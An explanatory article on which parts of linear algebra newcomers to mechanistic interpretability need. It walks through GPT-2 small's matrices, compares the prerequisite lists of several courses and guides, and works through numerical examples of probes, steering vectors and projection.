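# Linear algebra for interpretability newcomers: what guides recommend and what research uses

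## Where does linear algebra enter interpretability work?

Interpretability is the study of why AI systems do what they do, in terms that people can understand. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines it in roughly this way and adds that researchers have no clear consensus on the field's goals or standards of evidence. Researchers in one branch, mechanistic interpretability, have the narrower aim of reverse-engineering neural networks. They start from the numbers that a network learned in training and try to recover an algorithm that a person can follow, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) hoped that such work would explain known safety problems in language models and help people anticipate new ones.

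One well-known interpretability finding concerns how the language model GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" after the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, whose work Nanda summarises, traced this prediction to 26 of the model's attention heads, components that move information between word positions. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, some suppress the repeated name, and some copy the name that remains.

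Linear algebra enters interpretability work because a network holds all its information as lists of numbers, and mostly adds, scales and recombines those lists. In Nanda's words, "the main thing a model is capable of doing is linear algebra". A university course also covers determinants, canonical forms and the abstract theory of vector spaces. Guides for newcomers recommend linear algebra but disagree about which parts to learn. We therefore need to find out which parts of a course interpretability researchers use, and whether the published prerequisite lists match that use.

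### The elementary terms

A vector is a list of numbers, such as (3, 4), which one can picture as an arrow from the origin to that point. Its length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, here √(9 + 16) = 5. The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so (3, 4) · (2, 1) = 6 + 4 = 10. Two nonzero vectors are at a right angle exactly when their dot product is zero, as with (3, 4) and (4, −3). A large dot product can mean that two vectors point in similar directions, or merely that they are long. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by dividing each vector by its own length before taking the dot product. The result, called the cosine similarity, lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on direction.

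A linear map is a function from vectors to vectors that preserves addition and scaling. Adding two inputs adds their outputs, and doubling an input doubles its output. The function that sends (x, y) to (x + 2y, y, 3x) is linear, but the function that replaces negative numbers with zero is not. It sends 1 to 1 and −1 to 0, so the outputs add up to 1, but it sends the sum of the inputs, 0, to 0. Neural networks contain both kinds of function, and linear algebra stops applying at the nonlinear ones.

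A matrix is a grid of numbers that specifies a linear map. The linear example above has the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

with three rows and two columns, or "3 × 2" for short. Each output number is the dot product of one row with the input, so A sends (1, 1) to (3, 1, 3). One gets the same answer by adding the two columns, each scaled by the matching input number. It pays to be at ease with both readings, since the rows show what a matrix responds to and the columns show what it can produce.

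Multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of one map followed by the other. Let B be the 1 × 3 matrix (1 0 1), which adds the first and third entries of a vector. Then BA, which applies A and then B, is the 1 × 2 matrix (4 2). It sends (1, 1) to 6, just as B sends (3, 1, 3) to 6. The transpose of a matrix, written with a raised T, swaps its rows and columns, so $A^T$ is 2 × 3. Newcomers meet the transpose early because papers usually put the matrix to the left of the vector and code often puts it to the right, so the same weights appear transposed in one of the two. Nanda's own paper and code differ in this way, and Nanda apologises for it.

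A basis is a set of vectors from which one can build every vector in a space, by scaling and adding, in exactly one way. For pairs of numbers, the usual basis is (1, 0) and (0, 1), but (1, 1) and (1, −1) also work. The vector (5, 1) is 3 times (1, 1) plus 2 times (1, −1), so its coordinates in that basis are 3 and 2. A subspace is a set of vectors in which adding or scaling members always gives another member, such as all multiples of (1, 1), or all triples of the form (a, b, 0). The dimension of a space or subspace is the number of vectors in its basis, which is 1 for the multiples of (1, 1) and 2 for the triples.

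The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the subspace that its outputs fill. The matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

has rank 1, although it is 2 × 2, because every output is a multiple of (3, 1). In effect M takes the dot product of its input with (1, 2) and returns that many copies of (3, 1). It sends (2, −1), which is at a right angle to (1, 2), to zero.

### One token through GPT-2 small

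GPT-2 small is the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use it. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) takes one of its three test matrices from GPT-2 small. Like other modern language models, GPT-2 small is a transformer, a stack of identically built blocks that turns a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation lists a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 768 numbers, and 12 blocks with 12 attention heads each. Larger models have the same layout but bigger sizes. GPT-3, for example, has 96 blocks and vectors of 12,288 numbers.

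**Embedding.** A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each one has a number in the vocabulary. The text "Hello world" becomes the tokens 15496 and 995. The embedding matrix is 768 × 50,257, and its column numbered 995 is the starting vector for "world". Papers often write this step as the matrix multiplied by a vector with a 1 in place 995 and zeros everywhere else. Looking up the column gives the same result, and Nanda thinks it is almost never useful to picture the step as a product. *Transformers for software engineers*, on the blog Made of Bugs, also treats the embedding as a lookup table, but keeps the matrix view for later analysis that multiplies the embedding matrix by other matrices. The model then adds a second vector of 768 numbers that encodes the token's position in the text.

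**Residual stream.** Adding those two vectors gives the initial value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for each token position. Each of the 12 blocks contains an attention layer and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, and each layer adds a vector of 768 numbers to the stream. The final vector for "world" is therefore the sum of 26 vectors: the token's, the position's and 24 layer outputs. Made of Bugs describes every interaction with the stream as either a read, in which a component takes dot products with the stream, or a write, in which it adds a vector to the stream.

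Layer normalisation, a rescaling step, complicates each read. It subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. The division is not linear, since doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged. Elhage and colleagues fold the rest of the step into the neighbouring matrices and treat the division as one scale factor per vector. They handle biases, the constant vectors that a model adds after many of its matrix products, by giving every vector an extra entry that always equals 1. For example, the rule "double it and add 3" becomes the matrix (2 3) acting on (x, 1).

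**Attention head.** Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each head has three 64 × 768 matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn a residual stream vector into a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. The head takes the dot product of the query at "world" with the key at "Hello" and with the key at "world" itself. (Later positions do not count, because GPT-2 only lets information flow forwards.) After a fixed rescaling, a function named softmax turns these scores into positive fractions that sum to 1. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become 0.88 and 0.12. The head then averages the values in those proportions, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, of shape 768 × 64, turns the average back into a vector that fits the stream. Elhage and colleagues write the whole computation, for the output at position i, as

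$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position j and $A_{ij}$ is the fraction that goes to it. (This $A$ is the table of fractions, or attention pattern, and has nothing to do with the 3 × 2 example above.) If one holds the fractions fixed, everything left in the formula is linear.

$W_V$ has 64 rows, so its rank is at most 64 and it sends a subspace of at least 704 of the 768 dimensions to zero. Anything in that subspace has no influence on what the head copies. The head's output can also fill at most 64 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can therefore share one stream without interacting if they use separate subspaces.

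**MLP layer.** The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a 3,072 × 768 matrix, which gives 3,072 dot products, one for each neuron. A curved function, GELU, then acts on each result separately, pushing most negative numbers close to zero and leaving large positive ones almost unchanged. A 768 × 3,072 matrix turns the 3,072 results back into a vector for the stream. Made of Bugs describes each neuron as a pair of vectors, one for reading and one for writing, with a simple function of a single number between them. The MLP matrices in all 12 blocks contain 56.6 million numbers, which is the largest share of the model but less than half of it. The embedding matrix contains 38.6 million, and the matrices of all 144 attention heads contain 28.3 million.

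**Unembedding.** After the last block, the model takes one dot product for each token in the vocabulary, using a 50,257 × 768 matrix. The results are the logits, or raw scores, and softmax turns them into probabilities for the token that follows "world". In GPT-2, the unembedding matrix is the transpose of the embedding matrix. Nanda dislikes this arrangement because it makes the product of the two matrices symmetric. That product shows how each token would raise or lower the score of each possible next token with no layers in between. Because it is symmetric, "The" raises the score of a full stop exactly as much as a full stop raises the score of "The". English does not work like that, so the layers in between have to compensate.

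### Activations and weights

The walk-through mixes two sorts of numbers, and telling them apart clears up most confusion about shapes. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text, and weights are the numbers it learned in training, which stay the same for every text. Replacing "Hello" with another token changes the stream at "world" from the first attention layer onwards but leaves all the matrices the same.

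| Object in GPT-2 small | Size | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | 768 × 50,257 | weights |
| Residual stream, per position | 768 | activation |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ of one head | 64 × 768 each | weights |
| Query, key and value, per position | 64 each | activation |
| Attention pattern of one head, two tokens | 2 × 2 | activation |
| $W_O$ of one head | 768 × 64 | weights |
| MLP input matrix | 3,072 × 768 | weights |
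| Neuron outputs, per position | 3,072 | activation |
| MLP output matrix | 768 × 3,072 | weights |
| Unembedding matrix | 50,257 × 768 | weights |
| Logits, per position | 50,257 | activation |

Shape alone does not show which is which. The attention pattern is a grid of numbers used in multiplication like any other matrix, but the model computes it anew for each text.

Activations and weights call for different mathematics because activations come as a sample, while a weight matrix is a single function. Running a thousand prompts and recording the residual stream at one layer for the last token of each gives a thousand points in a 768-dimensional space. The natural questions about these points are partly statistical: where their centre lies, along which directions they spread, and how far a given point extends along a given direction. A weight matrix can be studied without running the model.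 The natural questions are which inputs it responds to, which outputs it can produce, and what it does in combination with a later matrix. Answering them involves rank, matrix products, and ways of splitting a matrix into simpler pieces, such as the singular value decomposition.

The separation has limits, and some of the newest work crosses it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix of a small language model into a sum of rank-1 pieces, each of which, like M above, reads along one vector and writes along another. Such a split is almost never unique. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix that leaves every vector unchanged is the sum of a piece that keeps only the part of a vector along (1, 0) and a piece that keeps only the part along (0, 1), but it is also the sum of similar pieces along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Nothing in the matrix itself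 favors either split. But if the model's activations only ever lie along (1, 1) or along (1, −1), the second split is much simpler, because each input needs one piece instead of two. The paper's method looks for pieces of which as few as possible matter on any given input, so it has to run the model on text even though it explains the weights.

Cao and colleagues link the two kinds more closely by pairing every piece of a weight matrix with one feature of the activations. To test whether the pieces meant anything, they gave a language model four text examples on which a piece was active and one taken from a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For a matrix from Google's Gemma-2-2B, the language model chose correctly 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance, with pieces from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. Some of the gap arises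 because Cao and colleagues also trained their pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output directly. The older method improved when they added just this training to it, but it still did worse.

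## What do curricula and mentors ask newcomers to know?

People who run interpretability courses mostly ask newcomers to know "linear algebra" without saying which parts. A few published lists name topics, but they conflict. Chinese students who adapted the core concepts of ARENA, a training programme in London, listed determinants as essential and the singular value decomposition (SVD) as an extra. Nanda's latest advice starts with SVD and leaves out determinants.

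### The topics in dispute

One small matrix from the previous section is enough to explain the terms on which the lists differ:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The trace of M is the sum of the entries on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which is 3 + 2 = 5. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix is the product of the entries on that diagonal minus the product of the other two, so for M it is 3 × 2 − 6 × 1 = 0. The determinant is the factor by which a matrix scales areas, or volumes in higher dimensions, with a minus sign if the matrix also mirrors them. M has rank 1, so it flattens the plane onto a line and shrinks every area to zero.

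An eigenvector is a nonzero vector that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. M sends (3, 1) to (15, 5) and (2, −1) to zero, so both are eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 5 and 0. The trace equals the sum of the eigenvalues and the determinant equals their product, counting repeated and complex eigenvalues, so M has trace 5 + 0 = 5 and determinant 5 × 0 = 0. Only square matrices have a trace, a determinant or eigenvalues.

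Every matrix of any shape has an SVD. It consists of a set of mutually perpendicular input directions, a matching set of mutually perpendicular output directions, and a strength for each pair, called a singular value. M has only one pair with a nonzero strength. It turns an input of length one along (1, 2) into an output of length √50, or about 7.1, along (3, 1). The number of nonzero singular values is the rank, so the SVD shows how many dimensions a matrix keeps and which ones.

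The last term is the orthogonal matrix, a square matrix whose columns have length one and are at right angles to each other. Multiplying vectors by an orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects them without changing their lengths or dot products.

### Nanda's two lists

Nanda and Smith wrote *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites* to make the field less intimidating. They thought people who want to move into AI research wildly overestimate the skills they need, and they kept the required part of their list short. Under linear algebra, they want readers to deeply understand four things: what a basis is, how to change basis, that a vector space is a geometric object that doesn't necessarily have a special basis, and that a matrix is a linear map.

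The previous section's example illustrates the point about vector spaces. The pairs (5, 1) and (3, 2) described the same arrow in two different bases, and neither pair is more correct. A newcomer who understands this won't assume that each of the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 activation means something on its own.

SVD, eigenvalues and orthogonal matrices are bonus topics on this list. Nanda and Smith phrase them as questions, such as why SVD is useful and how changing to an orthonormal basis (one whose vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other) differs from any other change of basis. They also ask for some probability and calculus. They think the biggest difference from ordinary machine learning is probably that an interpretability researcher needs to know the transformer's parts thoroughly.

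Their advice on code adds another piece of linear algebra, tensors, which are arrays that can have more than two axes. They warn that beginners with PyTorch, the standard library for building neural networks, mostly have trouble with rearranging and multiplying tensors. For example, a program may store the 12 query matrices in one block of GPT-2 small as a single 12 × 768 × 64 array. Nanda and Smith strongly recommend two tools for this, einops and einsum. With einsum, the programmer labels each axis, states which ones to multiply and add up, and can compute the queries of all 12 heads in one line. A first course in linear algebra usually stops at matrices, so mathematics graduates may have as much to learn here as other newcomers.

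The barebones guide is undated, but it describes an Andrej Karpathy video from August 2022 as new. It now opens with a link to another of Nanda's guides as a better place to start.

In September 2025 Nanda updated a much longer guide to becoming an interpretability researcher. Linear algebra is the only branch of mathematics that it marks as essential, and Nanda considers it by far the most valuable general mathematics for the field. Learners should be able to think fluently in vectors and matrices. To check that they can, Nanda suggests explaining a few topics to a language model and asking for corrections, and gives three examples: SVD and why it works, what changing basis means and why it matters, and the main differences between low-rank and full-rank matrices. (A full-rank matrix has the highest rank that its shape allows.)

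Nanda has therefore moved SVD from a bonus to the first example, added rank, and dropped eigenvalues and orthogonal matrices, but gives no reason for these changes. The omissions may not mean much, because the three topics now listed are examples and not a full syllabus. Nanda also advises newcomers not to bother with other areas of mathematics except for fun. That advice follows a request for basic probability, information theory, optimisation and vector calculus, so it rules out subjects such as topology or abstract algebra, not the rest of a linear algebra course.

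### ARENA's core concepts

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in machine learning engineering for AI safety. HDU CS Wiki, a Chinese student wiki, has an undated adaptation of ARENA's list of core concepts, titled *核心概念 / 知识* ("Core concepts / knowledge"). The students added their own remarks, so not every detail can be attributed to ARENA. For example, they comment that people in China mostly call the trace "the diagonal", although it is the sum of the diagonal's entries.

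According to the students, learners need to be very familiar with the following:

- linear transformations (another name for linear maps) and why they matter
- how matrix multiplication works
- the rank, trace, determinant and transpose of a matrix
- bases and "basic transformations", which is probably a slip for changes of basis

They then list other important topics that learners need not master: SVD, eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and special types of matrix such as symmetric, orthogonal and rotation matrices.

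This list ranks SVD and the determinant in the opposite order from Nanda's 2025 guide. The two lists otherwise agree fairly well, since both treat rank and (allowing for the slip) change of basis as essential. It is also odd that this list makes eigenvalues optional but requires the trace and the determinant, which are the sum and the product of the eigenvalues.

The wiki's low placement of SVD is hard to defend given one of its own self-test answers, about the rank of a product AB, where A is n × m and B is m × l. The rank of the product cannot exceed the rank of either factor, so it is at most the smallest of n, m and l. The students add that in transformers m is often much smaller than n and l, which produces large, low-rank matrices that people analyse with tools such as SVD. In GPT-2 small, for example, multiplying a head's $W_O$ by its $W_V$ gives a 768 × 768 matrix with 589,824 entries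 and a rank of at most 64. A learner who has mastered only the essentials can work out that the rank is low but lacks the tool for finding which 64 directions matter. The determinant doesn't help, because it is zero for every such product.

The ranking makes more sense as preparation for machine learning in general. ARENA's autumn 2026 programme spent one week on transformers and interpretability and others on reinforcement learning, model evaluation and a final project, with an optional first week on deep learning fundamentals. The wiki also describes linear algebra as the core of machine learning as a whole. General textbooks introduce rank, trace, determinant and transpose early, and whoever drew up the list may have followed that order. Neither ARENA's call for applicants nor the wiki gives an argument for putting determinants first.

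### A stricter requirement from Redwood Research

Redwood Research, the organisation behind the "John and Mary" study, used to run a similar course called MLAB. In *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp*, Redwood looked for strong programmers who were comfortable with about a year of university-level applied mathematics. It expected applicants to already know, for example, eigenvalues, eigenvectors and basic vector calculus.

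They also warned that participants would have to pick up two topics quickly. One was the Jacobian matrix, which records how fast each output of a function changes with each input. The Jacobian gives the best linear approximation to the function near a given point, so people can use it to apply linear algebra to the nonlinear parts of a network. The other was tensor diagram notation, a way of drawing products of many-axis arrays as boxes joined by lines. It does on paper roughly what einsum does in code.

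MLAB belongs to an earlier period. Redwood Research held it in January and August 2022 and has no plans to repeat it.

The table compares the four lists that name topics. "Absent" means only that a list does not mention the topic. Redwood Research asks for a year of applied mathematics, which would normally include most of the topics marked absent from its list.

| Topic | Nanda and Smith | Nanda, September 2025 | ARENA, as adapted by HDU CS Wiki | Redwood Research, 2022 |
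|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices and linear maps | essential | essential | essential | absent |
| Matrix multiplication | absent | absent | essential | absent |
| Basis and change of basis | essential | essential | essential | absent |
| Vector spaces without a special basis | essential | absent | absent | absent |
| Rank | absent | essential | essential | absent |
| Transpose | absent | absent | essential | absent |
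| Trace | absent | absent | essential | absent |
| Determinant | absent | absent | essential | absent |
| SVD | optional | essential | optional | absent |
| Eigenvalues and eigenvectors | optional | absent | optional | essential |
| Orthogonal matrices | optional | absent | optional | absent |
| Arrays with more than two axes | essential | absent | essential | learned on the course |

The bottom row draws on advice about both code and mathematics. The student-written wiki page marks einops and einsum as very important, as do Nanda and Smith.

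### Courses that name no topics

University courses are less specific. Northeastern University (2026) lists only linear algebra, probability, deep learning, Python and PyTorch as prerequisites for a spring course in which teams study how language models encode concepts from other academic fields, though the teams aim to produce publishable research papers. *Interpretable and Explainable AI*, a graduate course at Rutgers University, requires students to be comfortable with "basic linear algebra" and able to write and debug machine learning experiments. Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* lists no prerequisites, but three quarters of the grade depends on a project in which students reproduce a key figure from a published paper, which they could hardly do without working with matrices.

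Short programmes also state their requirements briefly. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*, which ran for two weeks in summer 2025, was for people new to mechanistic interpretability who had "basic familiarity in linear algebra". Participants built GPT-2 small and replicated research papers.

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course covers mechanistic interpretability without requiring linear algebra. Applicants need to understand roughly how developers train language models and what gradient descent does, which is to adjust the weights step by step to reduce the model's errors. BlueDot considers its own two-hour introductory course sufficient background. But interpretability is only one of several subjects in *Technical AI Safety*, and participants spend about 30 hours reading, writing and discussing. They learn what researchers have found and which problems remain open, without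 having to compute anything from a model's weights. A reader who wants only this kind of overview can reasonably put off the mathematics.

Theoretical work is at the other extreme. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a guide from 2022, lists only basic linear algebra, calculus and probability for people who want to do experiments. For theoretical research, it recommends a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and treats the ability to get into a top doctoral programme in either subject as a good sign. The mathematical side of such research tends to produce a theorem or a new formal framework, so skill in proof matters far more. The guide covers AI alignment in general and does not break the requirement down into topics, so it does not support the idea that an interpretability researcher needs the abstract half of a linear algebra course.

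ML Safety Scholars, a 2022 summer programme for undergraduates, recommended more linear algebra than it required. Applicants needed differential calculus, some programming, and either linear algebra or introductory statistics, so a student could enter with no linear algebra. In their notes on preparation, the organisers highly recommended some linear algebra to anyone who had none, and linked to full university courses from MIT, the University of Texas at Austin and Georgia Tech. The Georgia Tech course has four parts, including one on determinants and eigenvalues and another on orthogonality, symmetric matrices and SVD. The organisers also saw value in taking the subject several times from different teachers, because each one tends to bring out something new. None of the other documents covered here supports taking a full course as strongly, but this advice is for machine learning in general,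 and interpretability was a small part of the programme.

### How much time the guides allow

ARENA planned to send participants about eight hours of reading and exercises a few weeks before its bootcamp, scheduled for 5 October to 6 November 2026. The material covered "PyTorch, einops and some linear algebra". If the three topics got equal time, linear algebra would take less than three hours.

Three hours is far too little to learn the subject from scratch, but ARENA's eight hours of preparation are meant as revision for people the organisers have already selected. The organisers look for applicants with some knowledge of linear algebra, calculus and probability, and they used the same wording for the previous round, ARENA 8.0. Redwood's year of university mathematics, by contrast, describes what applicants had learned before they applied. The two figures therefore do not conflict, and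 they give no reason to think that people who attend ARENA know much less mathematics than those who attended MLAB.

Nanda allows at most a month for all the basics. In that month a newcomer is supposed to learn the mathematics, build a small transformer from scratch, learn the main interpretability techniques and at least one software library for them, get an overview of the research literature, and read at least one paper closely. Nanda does not say how long to spend on linear algebra, but the other tasks leave perhaps a week for it. Nanda sets this limit because he believes that people learn faster once they have a research project, and that they can fill any gaps later. Nanda also assumes that readers already know basic Python and have some idea of machine learning, and many people with that background will have met vectors and matrices.

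ARENA and Redwood Research both stated a mathematical requirement, but they seem to have checked programming most directly when selecting applicants. ARENA's applicants fill in a form, take a coding assessment and have an interview, and the call for applicants mentions no mathematics test. Redwood Research used online tests and a conversation, and the 2022 career guide advised people applying to MLAB to practise programming puzzles.

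### Where the lists agree and what they rest on

The lists agree more than the dispute over determinants suggests. Everyone who names topics includes matrices as linear maps and change of basis, except Redwood Research, whose organisers gave only one example from linear algebra. Nobody mentions canonical forms or asks newcomers to prove theorems. The lists differ mainly on SVD, eigenvalues and the determinant, and only the students' version of ARENA's list requires the determinant.

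This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these documents draw on each other and are closer to one shared opinion than to separate judgements. The organisers of ARENA based an early version of their curriculum on Redwood Research's MLAB, a deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton, and feedback from their own first round. Nanda and Smith recommend Hilton's curriculum as extra study. OAISI took some of its material from ARENA, Nanda's 2025 guide sends readers to ARENA's coding exercises, and the Chinese students recommend two videos by Nanda on linear algebra. But Redwood required eigenvalues and the adapted ARENA list makes them optional, so somebody must have reconsidered that topic.

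None of the guides offers evidence for choosing one topic over another, such as a count of the operations used in published papers or a comparison of newcomers who knew SVD with those who did not. Nanda and Smith present their list as their own view, and Nanda describes the 2025 guide as deliberately opinionated. These opinions are not measurements of what helps newcomers, but they deserve some weight because Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and has mentored many newcomers.

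Redwood Research comes closest to reporting results. Its first bootcamp had 28 participants, who rated it highly. Redwood later hired three of them and three of the teaching assistants, and several participants went on to work on alignment full time. But the organisers had picked strong programmers from many applicants, and many of them might have found such jobs anyway. The results also cover the whole bootcamp, including eight hours of programming a day, so they don't show how much knowing about eigenvalues helped.

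All four lists in the table also omit the dot product, cosine similarity and projection, which finds the part of a vector that lies along a given direction. These may have seemed too elementary to list, or may have been counted as part of being fluent with vectors. Yet Nanda's 2025 guide includes linear probes among the techniques every newcomer must be able to program. A linear probe tests whether an activation has some property by taking the activation's dot product with a learned vector and comparing the result with a threshold.

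## Which operations does work on activations need?

The common methods for studying activations need four operations: averaging vectors, adding them, taking dot products and subtracting projections. Projection needs the most care, because removing two directions from a vector by subtracting its projection onto each one separately gives a wrong answer unless the directions are orthogonal. Some methods for erasing a concept also need a covariance matrix, which comes from statistics.

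In this table, x is an activation and d is a direction of length one.

| Method | Purpose | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | read a property from an activation | compare x · d with a threshold |
| Steering vector | change the model's behaviour | x plus a multiple of d |
| Removal of a direction | test whether the model needs it | x − (x · d)d |
| Direct logit attribution | find which components favoured a token | dot product of a component's output with the token's unembedding vector |

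A made-up example can illustrate most of these operations, using activations with two numbers instead of 768. Suppose texts with positive sentiment have an average activation of (4, 5) and texts with negative sentiment have an average of (1, 1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction d = (0.6, 0.8). The activation to study is x = (2, 1).

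### Linear probes

The dot product of x with d is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The positive average scores 6.4 and the negative average 1.4, so a sensible threshold is the halfway point, 3.9. A probe with this threshold classifies x as negative. The vectors that score exactly 3.9 form the boundary, which is a line at a right angle to d. In a real model the boundary is also flat, but has 767 dimensions.

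Researchers can get d by subtracting one average from another, as here, or by training it. The usual training method is logistic regression, which adjusts the direction and the threshold until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four kinds of probe for telling true statements from false ones. Logistic regression and another trained linear probe were the most accurate, and the difference of averages did reasonably well. A small neural network did worse than the best linear probes, so at least for this task, there was no reason to use anything more complex than dot products.

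Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used the difference of averages to look for grammaticality in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They took grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, and subtracted one group's average activation from the other's. They then tested the resulting direction as a probe on 67 other sets of sentences, with errors such as "These dogs likes to jump". The probe succeeded on a set if it beat probes fitted to shuffled labels by at least 5 percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13.4% in the smallest model to 94.0% in Qwen3-14B.

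Ungrammatical sentences are usually also improbable, so the probes might have detected improbability rather than grammar. To check this, Li and Kim fitted probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model, which is good evidence against that explanation. But the direction is not purely grammatical, because grammar probes also succeeded in 11.2% of tests on other properties, such as plausibility, compared with 55.9% of tests on grammar.

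Before fitting, Li and Kim subtracted the average activation for each token so that the token's identity would not determine the result. Subtracting an average also makes zero a safe threshold. In the sentiment example, both averages have positive scores, 6.4 and 1.4, so a threshold of zero would label nearly everything positive. Subtracting the overall average, (2.5, 3), changes the scores to 2.5 and −2.5.

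A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. Researchers test this by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

### Steering vectors

The simplest change is to add a vector. Adding the difference (3, 4) to x gives (5, 5), which scores 7 and is on the positive side of the threshold. Researchers add such a vector at one or more layers while the model runs, and the later layers compute with the altered activations.

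Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested truth directions this way in LLaMA-2 models. They gave each model statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" and had it label each one true or false. They added a truth direction to the activations of false statements. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as it had for true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference of averages computed from statements about cities scored 0.77, and a direction from logistic regression on the same statements scored 0.13. The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate as classifiers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.55.

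A direction that classifies activations well can be a poor steering vector. Suppose two true statements have the activations (4, 3) and (−2, −3), and two false ones have (2, 3) and (−4, −3). The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0). Used as a probe with its threshold at zero, this direction gets two of the four wrong. The direction (1, −1) separates them perfectly, since both true statements score 1 and both false ones score −1, and logistic regression would find it. But adding a multiple of (1, −1) also changes the second number, which has nothing to do with truth in this example. Adding (2, 0) turns (2, 3) into (4, 3), the activation of the true statement with the same second number.

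Differences of averages can also fail as steering vectors. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) describes a speech model in which a linear probe could tell emotions apart, but the difference-of-averages directions for the high-arousal emotions were nearly identical. Steering worked as intended only for the one emotion whose direction was clearly different from the others. A newcomer can catch this problem by computing the cosine similarity between the directions before steering.

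Cosine similarity also helps researchers interpret a direction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester, and averaged the activations over the answers in each role to get a vector for that role. They subtracted the average of these role vectors from the average activation of the model answering as itself. In Qwen 3 32B, the resulting direction had a high cosine similarity with vectors for traits such as "transparent" and "grounded", and a low one with vectors for "enigmatic" and "dramatic". In the middle layer of each of the three models, the resulting direction had a similarity above 0.71 with the direction along which the role vectors varied most. Two unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would nearly always have a similarity close to zero.

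### Removing one direction

To remove d from x, one splits x into a multiple of d and a remainder at a right angle to d. If the multiple is cd, the remainder is x − cd, and its dot product with d must be zero. So x · d − c(d · d) = 0, which gives

$$c = \frac{x \cdot d}{d \cdot d}, \qquad \text{projection of } x \text{ on } d = \frac{x \cdot d}{d \cdot d}\, d$$

When d has length one, d · d is 1, so the projection of x onto d is (x · d)d. For x = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2 and the projection is (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting the projection from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along d because its dot product with d is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

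With the original difference (3, 4) in place of d, the dot product is 10 and must be divided by the squared length, 3² + 4² = 25. The projection is still 0.4 × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6). Omitting the division would give an incorrect remainder of (−28, −39), and dividing by the length, 5, instead of its square would give (−4, −7). Neither mistake raises an error when the program runs, because all the shapes are correct.

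The same operation is also a matrix. For a unit direction written as a column, the product $dd^T$ is a square matrix of rank 1 that sends any vector to its projection on d. Removal is then multiplication by $I - dd^T$, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged:

$$I - dd^T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

It sends (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), as before.

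Removal sets every score along d to zero, but a score of zero may not be neutral. In the sentiment example, the average negative text scores 1.4, so a vector that scores zero looks more negative than the average negative text. Subtracting the projection of x − m onto d instead, where m is the overall average, avoids this. For x, the result is (3.14, 2.52), which scores 3.9, the halfway value.

### Removing several directions

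A concept may take up more than one direction, and then the order of operations matters. Let u = (1, 0) and v = (0.5, 0.866), two unit directions 60° apart, and suppose we want to remove both from (1, 1). Every vector in the plane is a combination of u and v, so the result should be (0, 0). Removing u leaves (0, 1). The dot product of (0, 1) with v is 0.866, so then removing v leaves (0, 1) − (0.433, 0.75) = (−0.433, 0.25), which has a component of −0.433 along u. Subtracting both projections from the original vector at once leaves (−0.683, −0.183), which is also wrong.

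This happens because v partly points along u, so subtracting a multiple of v puts some of u back. Replacing u and v with an orthonormal basis of the subspace they span, meaning all their linear combinations, fixes the problem. The Gram–Schmidt process builds this basis by keeping u, subtracting from v its projection on u to get (0, 0.866), and rescaling the result to length one to get (0, 1). For each further direction, it subtracts the projections on all earlier basis vectors and rescales what is left. Removing (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (1, 1) gives (0, 0) in either order.

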